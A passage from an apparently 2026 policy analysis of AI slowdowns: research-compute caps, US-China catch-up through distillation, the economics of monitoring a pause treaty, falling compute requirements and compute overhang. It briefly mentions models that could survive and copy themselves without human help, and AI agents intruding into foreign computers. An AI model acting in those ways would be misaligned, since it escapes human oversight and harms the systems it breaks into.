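With $\eta = 2$, revenue rises by 64 percent. With $\eta = 1$, it does not change, because lower prices cancel the extra sales. Anthropic's expensive short-notice rentals in the third quarter suggest that customers wanted more than it could serve. But a cap on the whole industry would free compute at every developer at once, so prices would fall further than if only one company freed compute.

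In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had $11.6 billion in revenue and spent $5.6 billion on compute. If it divided its compute as in the example, a 64 percent rise in revenue would bring in another $7.4 billion a quarter, more than its entire compute bill. The number of chips this money could buy would depend on supply. Factories could not expand quickly, so much of the money might only raise chip prices.

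If the cap is a percentage of a developer's compute, every additional chip increases the amount of research permitted. Suppose the extra revenue shortened the doubling time of the developer's compute from six months to five. Gan's formula would then give a delay of 6.7 months instead of 9.1 for a cut in the research share from 64 to 15 percent.

A regulator could prevent this by capping research compute at a fixed number of H100-equivalents. The developer could still buy chips for its customers, but its research compute would stop growing. Under the same formula, a fixed limit equal to 15 percent of the developer's initial compute would delay arrival by almost four years. Companies would resist a fixed limit much more than a percentage cap and would have a stronger reason to hide chips. A regulator could also begin with a percentage cap and lower it as the developer's total compute grew.

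## How rivals respond when one country slows, or both

A cap on research compute imposed by Congress or California would not bind developers in China. If they continued at full speed, they would eventually reach the level at which the Americans had slowed, and could then determine how fast the frontier advances. How soon that would happen depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from following American developers.

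### How far behind the followers are

Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. In mid-2026 China's Moonshot released Kimi K3 and claimed that it performed about as well as the best American models. A joint assessment by the US and UK governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Kimi K3 was also the best open-weight model at the time, so open-weight models trailed the best American models by about as much as Chinese models did.

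The gap is probably smallest in programming. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to beat proprietary rivals on a major coding benchmark. This matters for a slowdown because AI research is largely programming.

Release dates may make the gap between US and Chinese models look smaller than it is. ChinaTalk points out that OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to account for this, which would bring the average gap to about nine months. But the gap may be closing. The Washington Post reported in July 2026 that it had shrunk from the six to ten months observed a year earlier.

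These figures all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. For a slowdown, the more important figure is the catch-up time, which is how long the followers would need to reach the American frontier if it stopped moving. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that this is a forecast and therefore more uncertain. It depends on the followers' compute and talent, and on how much AI speeds up their research.

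### What followers get from leaders

Methods, data and model outputs pass from leading developers to followers, a process called diffusion. The best-documented form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk.

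Protecting a model's parameters from theft does not prevent distillation, because the follower needs only the model's answers. CNAS (2026) adds that American data centres generate these answers, which frees the follower's scarce chips for other work. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can distil from that model.

Followers benefit from leaders in other ways too. They can hire the leaders' researchers, or buy training data and practice environments for less some months after the leaders did. Even knowing that something is possible helps them. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

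According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the American lead from compute roughly in half. The institute puts the top American labs' compute at about 16 times that of Chinese labs, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months, based partly on DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model.

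The remaining 6.5 months are close to the measured gap of seven months. But if the true gap is nine months, either compute is worth more than 13 months or Chinese developers recover only about four. ChinaTalk thinks they recover somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one of several channels.

Analysts disagree about how much of China's progress is copied. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* treats Chinese models' steady lag of a few months behind American ones as a sign that Chinese developers repeatedly distil American models and then release their own. The steady lag is weak evidence, since two countries whose compute grew at the same rate could also stay a constant distance apart. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and that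 Chinese labs have made genuine innovations. Chinese labs can be both copying and innovating, because a developer needs skilled researchers to make good use of what it copies.

American developers are also making distillation harder. They now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic, early evidence suggests this has cut the data harvested by 90 to 99 percent. But resellers in China still offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and customers can see every action the model takes while programming, even when its reasoning is hidden. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

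### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

A follower that learns from the leader will slow down when the leader does, because it has less left to learn. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes this by adding a second country to his model of the takeoff period. The follower's capability $F_B$ grows at the speed

$$\frac{dF_B}{dt} = a + \delta\,(F - F_B)$$

Here $a$ is the speed of the follower's own research, $F$ is the leader's capability, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. In the full model, $a$ increases as the follower's compute and models improve, but a constant $a$ shows the main effect.

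If the leader halts at a gap of $G_0$, diffusion is fast at first and fades as the gap closes. Only the follower's own research remains at the end. The follower catches up after

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln(1+u), \qquad u = \frac{\delta G_0}{a}$$

The ratio $u$ is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, measured at the moment of the halt. For a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, $u$ is about 3.9, so diffusion provided 80 percent of its progress before the halt. The follower closes half the gap in less than four months and needs more than eight to close the rest.

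In Gan's full model, diffusion provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. That share comes from a diffusion rate that Gan chose, rather than measured, to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States. The same one-year catch-up would require diffusion to provide 94 percent of progress if the initial lead were four months instead of six, and 58 percent if it were eight months.

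Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would take only around six months to catch up if the United States paused. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. Six months is about what one would expect if the Chinese company kept progressing at the same speed during the pause. The evidence of distillation suggests that it would slow down somewhat, so the true figure is probably higher.

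If the leader slows instead of stopping, the follower can overtake it only if the follower's research is faster than the leader's. Otherwise the gap narrows and then levels off. But a smaller gap takes less time to close, so a leader that has slowed for a year can't then stop completely for as long before the follower catches up.

### Can the United States afford to slow alone?

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it can. He thinks the main American advantage is its compute, about nine times China's, and that the lead of a few months in research matters less. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this gives about 1.9 times the research speed at equal capability. This matches Gan's research elasticity of 0.5, since

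$$3.5^{0.5} = 1.87$$

An American lab could therefore give up part of its lead to improve safety and security, then match its rival's research speed with a fraction of its compute. Parrack also thinks that a slower pace might not delay progress much overall. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of these delays.

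The United States could also make much wider use of AI even if both countries had equally good models. If China put half its compute into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for running AI in its economy and armed forces:

$$\frac{9 - 0.5}{0.5} = 17$$

An American lab's advantage in research compute determines how far it can slow down. In Gan's model, a leader keeps its lead if it puts at least as much compute into research as the follower, assuming that both use it equally well and that their compute grows equally fast. The table applies this rule to several estimates of the compute advantage, with both labs initially putting 50 percent of their compute into research. The catch-up times are for a six-month lead and come from Gan's calculations, with the two middle rows interpolated.

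| Leader's compute advantage | Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time if the leader halts (months) | Lowest research share that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 58 times, implied by Gan's main example | 0.13 | 12.0 | 0.9% |
| 16 times (Institute for Progress) | 0.25 | About 9.5 | 3% |
| 3.5 times (Parrack) | 0.53 | About 7 | 14% |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 | 50% |

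The 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean proposed would be comfortably safe if the advantage is 16-fold, but only just safe if it is 3.5-fold. Parrack's figure may describe only the best-equipped Chinese company. If the American lab in his comparison is OpenAI, the Chinese lab would have had about 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than a quarter of all the chips Chinese companies owned, including the likely number of smuggled ones.

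ChinaTalk also concludes that a cap would eliminate a good part of the United States' lead but probably not all of it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a large cut in compute shortens the lead by fewer months than one might expect. By the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead. Cutting the American research share from 50 to 15 percent would reduce a 16-fold advantage to just under fivefold and the lead from 13 months to about seven. If distillation still recovered half of that lead, between three and four months would remain, but if it still recovered 6.5 months, the lead would nearly disappear.

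If a rule instead made American labs hold back their models for six more months while they kept developing new ones, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the true American lead or even widen it. But the rule would not slow progress at the frontier.

### How a unilateral slowdown could go wrong

The Chinese government could combine its companies' chips. The AI Futures Project pointed out in an earlier post that capability depends on how much compute a single project has, and that both countries divide theirs among many companies. If China concentrated its chips better than the United States did, it could catch up or take the lead.

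The ownership estimates make this a serious objection. Including about 700,000 smuggled H100e, Chinese companies owned roughly 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, about as many as OpenAI used. A Chinese project with half of them would have had about the same research compute as OpenAI, the case in the last row of the table. In that case, OpenAI could not have slowed down at all without eventually losing its lead, unless the American labs also pooled their chips.

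Chinese companies need most of those chips to serve their customers, so pooling them would take computing power away from those services. The chips are also harder to use together. Nvidia's links between chips are over ten times as fast as the standard connection of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei's newer system reaches less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth. These problems make a successful pooled project less likely, but an American slowdown would give China more reason to attempt one.

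The compute advantage could also shrink if export controls failed. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) criticised US officials for taking months to close known gaps in the rules, though it concluded that the controls had slowed China substantially. Controls can hold back a whole industry more easily than they can stop a single training run, because a country short of chips can still give one project enough. CEPA expects chip restrictions to give American companies a few years, after which Chinese manufacturers may supply their own market.

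Theft of American models could erase the country's lead over China overnight. Supporters of pacing cite this risk as a reason to slow down, because American labs cannot yet keep out the intelligence service of a major country. According to the AI Futures Project, a race might give China the most capable models soon after American companies finished them. If the companies slowed down and used the time to improve security, the United States might have a larger lead when it mattered most. If security did not improve, a slower company would still have its models stolen, and its lead would be smaller to begin with.

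The AI Futures Project also notes that the United States could speed up again if China was about to overtake it. But it would be difficult to notice this in time, because outsiders judge Chinese progress largely by released models, and a secret government project might release none. An American lab would also need time to restart large training runs.

Many who worry about China would rather increase the US lead than use it to slow down. Anthropic has argued that closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A larger lead would also leave more room to slow down later. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

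### Slowing down the wrong way

The choice of rule matters more when a rival keeps racing. Gan calculated the chance of a catastrophe anywhere in the world if the leader slowed and the follower did not. He used the 75 percent scenario from his study of racing labs.

| Leader's policy | Global risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% |
| Only older models may help with research | 87% |
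| Research share of 2.5% | 57% |
| Research share of 5%, safety share of 25% | 41% |
| 12-month pause with continued safety research | 29% |

The limit on monthly risk and the rule on older models would lower the risk of the leader's own development from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively. But they raise the global risk because they slow the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff period, when models are most dangerous. The follower can then catch up, leaving two countries with very capable models, one of them with weak safety practices. A fixed research share instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

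This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's view that limiting risk directly is the best rule. However, the results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate and does nothing to slow itself down. If China responded to an American slowdown with its own safety rules, the comparison could change. The AI Futures Project thinks this is possible, but nobody has tested it.

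Very strict caps fail because they let the follower overtake. A research share of 0.06 percent was best for three labs without a foreign rival, but with one, the follower would overtake after about 14 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing alone. A longer delay would require an agreement with China.

### Why an agreement becomes harder to keep

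In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe is 27 percent if both countries pause for 12 months, barely less than if the leader pauses alone for that long. But an agreement allows a longer pause, and the risk falls to 7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month pause. Gan assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes the takeoff period, perhaps because that country uses its AI to protect the rest of the world. If each country's development stayed dangerous until that country had completed the period, the risk with a 24-month pause would be 79 percent.

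Each country would also be tempted to continue in secret. Gan studies when monitoring can prevent this, using made-up values for what each outcome is worth to a country: 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it continues in secret and succeeds. If the other country discovers the violation in time, it restarts its own program and both race.

1. A country that cheats gets 1.0 if caught in time and 3.2 if not. Pausing is at least as good if the chance of being caught in time is 32 percent or more.
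2. The chance of being caught in time depends on the rate of monitoring, $m$, and on the response window, $w$, which is the number of months before cheating succeeds. It equals $1 - e^{-mw}$, so $mw$ must be at least 0.383.
3. Monitoring costs each country $27m$, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing. Neither country will pay more than it gains, so $m$ can be at most $1.5/27$, or 0.056.
4. Together these conditions require a response window of at least $0.383/0.056$, or about 6.9 months.

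At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up in secret, so cooperation is possible. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Time a secret program needs to catch up (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperation |
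|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring equals the gain after 18.9 months. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection. Gan also calculates how this date shifts if one of the conditions changes.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation holds |
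|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting after a discovery takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The follower's own research is about a quarter as fast as the leader's | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

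The planned pause in this example lasts 36 months. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. After that, too little time remains before the scheduled restart for a secret program to catch up.

A pause would run out of time only because compute keeps growing. An agreement that also stopped the installation of new AI chips would remove that cause, and this term would be easier to check because the chips have few suppliers. Without the term, the countries would have to spend more and more on inspection to maintain the same pause.

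The exact dates deserve little weight because they depend on the assumed risks. If Gan replaces the made-up risks with those from his 75 percent scenario, cooperation becomes possible only after six months of pausing and fails after ten. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, it fails almost immediately unless monitoring is cheaper. The Institute for Progress estimates a 16-fold compute advantage, which is close to the row in which cooperation ends after eight months.

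Gan also assumes that a secret program succeeds once it passes the leader's frozen level. But in his main example, the leader still completes the takeoff period first after restarting, so a government that cared only about who finishes first would have less reason to fear cheating by a follower. However, monitoring just strong enough to discourage cheating would miss about two-thirds of attempts, which many governments would find unacceptable. The model also leaves out the risk that inspections to show compliance will reveal other military secrets, which was one of the main obstacles in past arms control.

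### Two proposals for an agreement

MIRI's treaty would stop development as soon as governments agreed to it. Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, allows several more years of progress and then a pause. The United States and China lead both agreements.

| | MIRI's treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Starts as soon as possible and could last decades | Agreement in 2029, pause from 2035 to 2040 |
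| Threshold | No training above $10^{24}$ FLOP; approval and monitoring from $10^{22}$ | Pause at the level of top human experts |
| Counting chips | Governments find existing chips and track new ones | Countries declare their compute and inspectors count chips |
| Inspection | Lasting physical access at first, tamper-resistant devices on chips later | Audits of data centres; training only in audited clusters |
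| Research | Bans on work that leads towards superintelligence | Developers publish all AI research |

MIRI's limit is already below the training compute of current models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because better methods let developers do more with the same amount. They would also restrict research, since it produces those better methods. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

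Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. An H100 performs about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at its peak 8-bit speed. If it achieved half of that in practice, 16 of them would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in about a week, but would need two years to reach $10^{24}$:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

A hidden group of chips within the limit could therefore do small training runs but could not quickly train a model above the ban's threshold. Someone could still connect many such groups, so governments would have to look for unusually large total numbers of chips. MIRI's plan also requires them to locate existing chips, because even a small fraction of the world's stock could be enough for a secret project.

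Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. The AI Futures Project suggests modifying data centres so that their chips can run finished models but not train new ones. Inspectors would no longer need to classify every job. The group wants development of this equipment to start early, because governments that agreed to a pause without it might have to shut down most of their AI chips.

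Publishing all research, as Plan A requires, would make secret work easier to recognise. But it would also help the follower catch up before the pause, so the American government would have to accept a smaller lead. Gan's results suggest that an agreement between more equal countries is harder to keep.

The AI Futures Project and MIRI both recognise that a country could openly break the agreement and resume development with its existing chips. The AI Futures Project worries that chips accumulated during a pause could cause very fast progress if the agreement collapsed, so it proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". MIRI would leave existing chips in use and rely on inspection, sanctions and, if necessary, stronger measures. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more to respond, but they chose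 the milder approach to preserve the benefits of current AI.

China and the United States could not enforce a pause indefinitely by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading developers elsewhere would catch up in a couple of years, so the two countries would have to bring nearly all others into the pause or deny them chips.

### Where official talks stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, but the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology,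 according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The channel's present purpose is narrower than verification, though it could one day help with that. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might be one reason to send an alert. Both governments would first need to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. By mid-November, neither had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in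 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders also promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. None of the commitments they announced limits training, research compute or chip numbers, and none lets inspectors into data centres.

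The dispute over chips makes such limits harder to negotiate. The US rule on rented chips came out three days before the meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship allowed. He thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a pause while it is behind.

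## Why the leverage may shrink over time

A limit on compute works only while dangerous AI takes a lot of compute to build, and each year it takes less. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training data and training methods, so developers can reach a given capability with fewer computing operations. Chips also get cheaper. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 by 2021, as Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

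### How fast the requirement falls

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a fixed capability by $a$ each year. If the capability needs $C_0$ operations today, it will need only $C$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/C)}{\ln a}\ \text{years}$$

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60 for $a$, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that needs $10^{26}$ FLOP today would need $10^{24}$ FLOP after 4.2 years at the slow rate and 1.1 years at the fast one.

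The lowest of these estimates covers only pretraining. It dates from 2024, when Anson Ho and others compared language models released between 2012 and 2023. Dario Amodei guessed a similar figure, about 4, in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and arrived at 6. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale and assumed that

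$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

where $F$ is training compute and $b$ is the quality of the methods and data. The slope $k$ comes from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at several sizes. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$. With $\Delta b = 0.297$ and $k = 0.168$, that factor is about 6.

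Because $k$ is in an exponent, small errors in it change the result a lot. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives about 20.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The data cover only 2023 to 2025, so each line depends on few models. A commenter on the full post thought the result was an overestimate, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks.

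Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how badly this method can go wrong. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate held for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or more than 200 million. The newsletter's best guess is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

| Annual reduction in compute needed | Basis | Years from $10^{26}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
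|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and others, 2024 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 2.0 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's forecast for the following year | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI's weighted average | 1.1 |

All these rates come from years when the leaders kept training larger models, which helped followers. Distillation can make a small model seem very efficient, because researchers usually count only that model's own training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the compute.

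Some methods also mainly help developers with a lot of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with old and new designs. The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was about 8-fold at an easy performance target and 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. For models trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold.

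If this is right, compute requirements have fallen more slowly for small developers than the headline rates suggest, and limiting compute would also hold back some of the gains from better methods. But the largest model in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, so this is a long extrapolation. It also leaves out improvements since 2023, including training models to reason.

### Thresholds and the number of actors to watch

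MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP. If a dangerous model would take $10^{26}$ FLOP to train when the treaty began, the limit would start with a hundredfold safety margin. Better training methods would use up that margin in about one to four years. Governments would have to lower the limit before then or restrict research into more efficient training. If efficiency improved tenfold each year, a limit fixed at $10^{26}$ FLOP would, after two years, allow models that would take $10^{28}$ FLOP to train today.

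Lower compute requirements also increase the number of chip owners who could carry out a training run of concern. At half its peak speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100s finishes a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about 12 days, and a cluster of 1,000 finishes a $10^{24}$ FLOP run in the same time. The roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025 could form at most 160 clusters of 100,000, but 16,000 clusters of 1,000. Most owners of the smaller clusters would never attempt such a run, but inspectors would need some way to tell which ones did.

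The growing stock of chips adds to the problem. If the world's compute triples each year while the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third, the share of the world's chips needed for that capability falls to a ninth. An inspection system that found 99.9 percent of the chips in 2025 would have missed about 20,000 H100e, enough for a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about two months. Barnett therefore cares more about the absolute number of untracked chips than about their share.

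### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments, including better algorithms, that could make restraint harder or impossible. They fall into four groups: governments losing track of the hardware, training thresholds no longer working, someone developing a dangerous model, and restraint becoming politically unacceptable.

He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two are the discovery of a more efficient way to train and of a new approach to AI, since nobody can make people forget either one. The others are the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, its release, and the release of a model that can survive and copy itself without human help. Reversing the spread of chips is difficult but not hopeless, and a government that refuses inspections can later agree to them.

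A dangerous model would weaken control over compute even if its developer never released it. The parameters of the leading open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and training leaves many copies on different machines. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Because a few processors can run a finished model, governments would have to watch small clusters as well as large ones. Barnett concludes that restraint has to come before such a model exists.

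His paper does not estimate how likely each development is or when it might happen, and he says there may be no clear sign before a point of no return. It is therefore better evidence of how governments could lose control than of how soon. The measures he recommends would be useful whether these developments come soon or much later, and would cost relatively little now. For example, governments could limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead. They could also require new chips to report their location and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections.

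### Training across many sites

Developers who cannot assemble a large cluster may be able to train models across small ones linked together. This still takes a great deal of compute in total, but it doesn't require a single large building that satellites can see and inspectors can visit. Frontier companies and smaller groups both publish research on making this kind of training more efficient.

Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or having internet providers look for unusual data traffic between sites. But a lower size limit means more inspections, and a capable adversary might disguise the traffic. Barnett expects that intelligence agencies might have to find some operations directly.

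A more immediate problem is that rules binding only frontier developers would not cover the chips those developers don't use, which made up about 10 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. A rule for data-centre owners would cover far more of those chips, since most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

### Whether small developers will approach the frontier

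Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that small developers will approach the frontier even if the leaders keep spending more. They judge a model by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and use a published relation between loss and training compute:

$$L(C) = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

More compute lowers a model's loss, but by less and less, and never below 1.7. In one example, two developers each start with a $1,000 training budget. One keeps its budget at $1,000, while the other increases it about 3.6-fold each year. For both, better chips and methods increase what a dollar buys about 3.9-fold a year.

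By this formula, the difference in loss peaks at about 0.20 after just over three years, then shrinks to 0.09 after ten. By then the leader spends more than $300 million on a model, over 300,000 times as much as its rival. The paper calls the period of large advantage a "governance window", when rules can still target a few organisations.

But the small developer falls further behind in time. Under the same assumptions, it reaches the leader's year-five level almost five years late and the leader's year-ten level more than nine years late. A government that wants to delay a particular capability needs to know this lag. The difference in loss matters more for judging whether the leader's extra capability is worth anything. The authors concede that small differences in loss can sometimes be decisive, especially in contests between AI systems.

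The paper's data are stronger evidence for the spread of AI use than for the spread of AI development. On a benchmark, the best models within a fixed price range quickly approached the best models overall, but a company with a large budget may have trained those cheap models. With model size as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap appeared constant or growing. The paper also leaves open whether its model applies to reinforcement learning and AI-generated data, both of which now matter a great deal at the frontier.

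Pilz and colleagues explain why the leading developers can keep their lead as efficiency improves. Efficiency gains have an "access effect", which lets more developers afford a given capability, and a "performance effect", which lets every developer do more with the same budget. The largest investors can use new methods too, so they usually reach new capabilities first. Monitoring the largest clusters can therefore give early warning of new dangers even after older capabilities have spread.

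The leaders lose this advantage if models reach a performance ceiling, where more compute no longer makes the models more useful. Software that reads handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s. The leaders' scores continued to rise in 2026, so frontier models have not yet reached a general ceiling.

A deliberate slowdown has some of the same effect as a ceiling, because the leaders stop using better methods to advance while everyone else can still use them to catch up. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of capability. Even with no additional chips, a developer with a tenth of the training compute behind a halted leader's best model would match that model after 2.1 years if the compute needed to do so fell threefold a year, after one year if it fell tenfold a year, and after about seven months if it fell 60-fold a year.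 Catching up would take longer to the extent that those rates depended on learning from ever-better leading models.

### Chips that pile up during a slowdown

A slowdown can also lead to a burst of progress later. If developers pause capability research while factories keep delivering chips, they will restart with much more compute than they had when they stopped. This is the compute overhang objection to pausing AI.

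Gan's arrival formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a developer pauses for 12 months at the start of the takeoff period, and its compute grows by a factor of $m$ during the pause. Growth then resumes at a doubling every six months. With a research elasticity of 0.5, the time $s$ from restart to arrival, in months, satisfies

$$\sqrt{m}\,\left(2^{s/12} - 1\right) = 1.828$$

| Compute during the 12-month pause | From restart to arrival (months) | Net delay (months) |
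|---|---|---|
| Does not grow | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Doubles | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| Quadruples | 11.2 | 5.2 |

If compute keeps growing at its usual rate during the pause, the pause loses more than half its effect. Progress is also faster afterwards, so people have less time to react to each new model. Response time shrinks under a treaty for the same reason. With an elasticity of 1, a pause during which compute quadrupled would delay arrival by less than three months.

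Such a large jump requires that chips keep accumulating, that developers can move them quickly to research, that research speeds up substantially with more compute, and that the restriction ends abruptly. Chips that serve customers during a pause may still be committed to them by contract when it ends, though a developer expecting the pause to end could write contracts that let it take the chips back.

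Factory capacity limits how large a compute overhang can grow during a pause in research, because a pause does not let factories make more chips than they otherwise could. Investors might also finance fewer new chips if they expected developers to need less compute. But demand for chips could stay high if a cap on research compute shifted that compute to paying customers.

Limiting the chips themselves avoids most of the problem. In the first row of the table, compute does not grow during the pause, and the full 12-month delay remains. Factories could not make up a year's missing production immediately, provided nobody had stockpiled finished chips. A regulator that restricted research instead could lift the restriction in stages, which would spread out the jump. Neither measure prevents the build-up of unused methods that Lifland warned about.

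The overhang is a stronger objection to a short pause in research than to a lasting limit on compute. It also does not mean that a pause would bring advanced AI sooner than no pause. That could happen only if developers had more compute or better methods when the pause ended than they would have had by then without it.

### Rising costs at the frontier

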